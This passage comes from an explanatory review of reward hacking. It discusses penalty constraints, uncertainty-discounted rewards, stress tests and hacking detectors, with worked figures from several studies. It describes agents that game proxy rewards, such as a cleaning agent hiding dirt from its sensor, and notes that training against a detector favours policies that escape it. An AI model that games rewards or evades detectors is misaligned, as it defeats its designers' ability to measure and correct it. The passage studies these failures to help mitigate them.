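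Osei proves this guarantee but tests a fixed penalty of 2 per violation rather than a hard limit. Hiding a patch raises the sensor count by 1, so the agent loses 1 overall. With a penalty of 0.5, it would still have gained 0.5. The penalised agent covered no dirt and delivered two of the four patches. Its reported cost of 1 means it was still carrying a third patch at the end, although Osei writes that it had stopped abandoning dirt.

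The penalty may not account for all of the improvement. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and performance fell back toward that of the agent without a penalty. The experiment also used only one layout.

Osei could write an exact cost because the environment has only two known exploits. In a less artificial setting, Shihab and colleagues found that constraints on behaviour reduced hacking by 28.1% and performance by 5.7%. Constraints also don't cover requirements the designer has overlooked. Bora did not expect his humanoid to walk with a twisted waist, so he would have had no reason to limit it.

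### Discounting uncertain rewards

A learner may be able to recognise unreliable rewards without a list of exploits. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five value estimates and measures how much they disagree, then adds the disagreement among three simulated human annotators. If $\mu$ is the average value estimate for an action and $U$ is the combined disagreement, the agent chooses the action with the highest

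$$\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda U}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an action with an estimated value of 8 and a disagreement of 3 scores 2. An action with a value of 5 and a disagreement of 0.1 scores about 4.5, so the agent chooses it instead.

Singha tested this on a 10-by-10 grid with three traps that give a misleading reward. Over the last 100 episodes, visits to the traps fell from about 4,290 with a standard algorithm to 274. The average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Singha attributes the low reward to avoiding the traps, but reaching the goal is worth 10, so the agent probably rarely reached it and would have stopped gaming the reward without learning the task.

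The formula also has a problem with negative values, which Singha's proofs exclude. All rewards on the Gymnasium pendulum are zero or negative. If two actions both have a value of −100, the one with no disagreement scores −100 and the one with $\lambda U = 1$ scores −50, so the agent would choose the less certain action. Adding a constant to the reward could fix this, as long as the agent cannot end the episode early.

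The method assumes that larger errors in the reward come with more disagreement. This assumption fails when everyone makes the same mistake. Judges could have done so when the robot hand in Christiano and colleagues' experiment only appeared to grasp an object, and their agreement would have made a false reward look reliable.

### Stress tests and detectors

A designer can also test the evaluator by looking for behaviour that scores well but fails the task. Before training any agent, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that hid dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and 0 deliveries, while the one that delivered dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries. Because the reward scores both policies almost equally, it cannot train an agent to prefer cleaning.

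A hand-written test covers only the exploits that somebody thinks of. Training an agent on the proxy and checking it with a separate success measure searches more widely, but finding no exploits this way tells us only about learners of similar strength. In Pan and colleagues' merging task, a test with a small network would have missed the exploit that larger networks found.

Detectors look for hacking in trained policies or during training. Shihab and colleagues combined six of them. On the expert-labelled episodes, 78.4% of the alarms were correct and the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking. Hacking occurred in 21.3% of those episodes, so in 1,000 of them the detectors would catch 174 of 213 cases, with about 48 false alarms. If hacking occurred in only 2% of episodes and the error rates stayed the same, they would catch 16 of 20 cases, with about 60 false alarms.

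The detector that contributed most compares the proxy reward with the true objective, so it can be used only where a measure of success already exists. Pan and colleagues tried detectors that need only a trusted policy and measure how differently a new policy acts in the same situations. One detector gave a hacking policy a higher score than an acceptable one 88% of the time on the COVID task, but only 57% of the time on a traffic task (guessing would give 50%). Every detector they tried fell below 60% on at least one task.

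Using a detector's output as part of the reward brings back the original problem, because training then favours policies that the detector misses. Pan and colleagues therefore say that such a detector has to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. Keeping the detector out of training avoids this, but a designer who keeps retraining until the detector flags nothing is still selecting for policies that escape detection.
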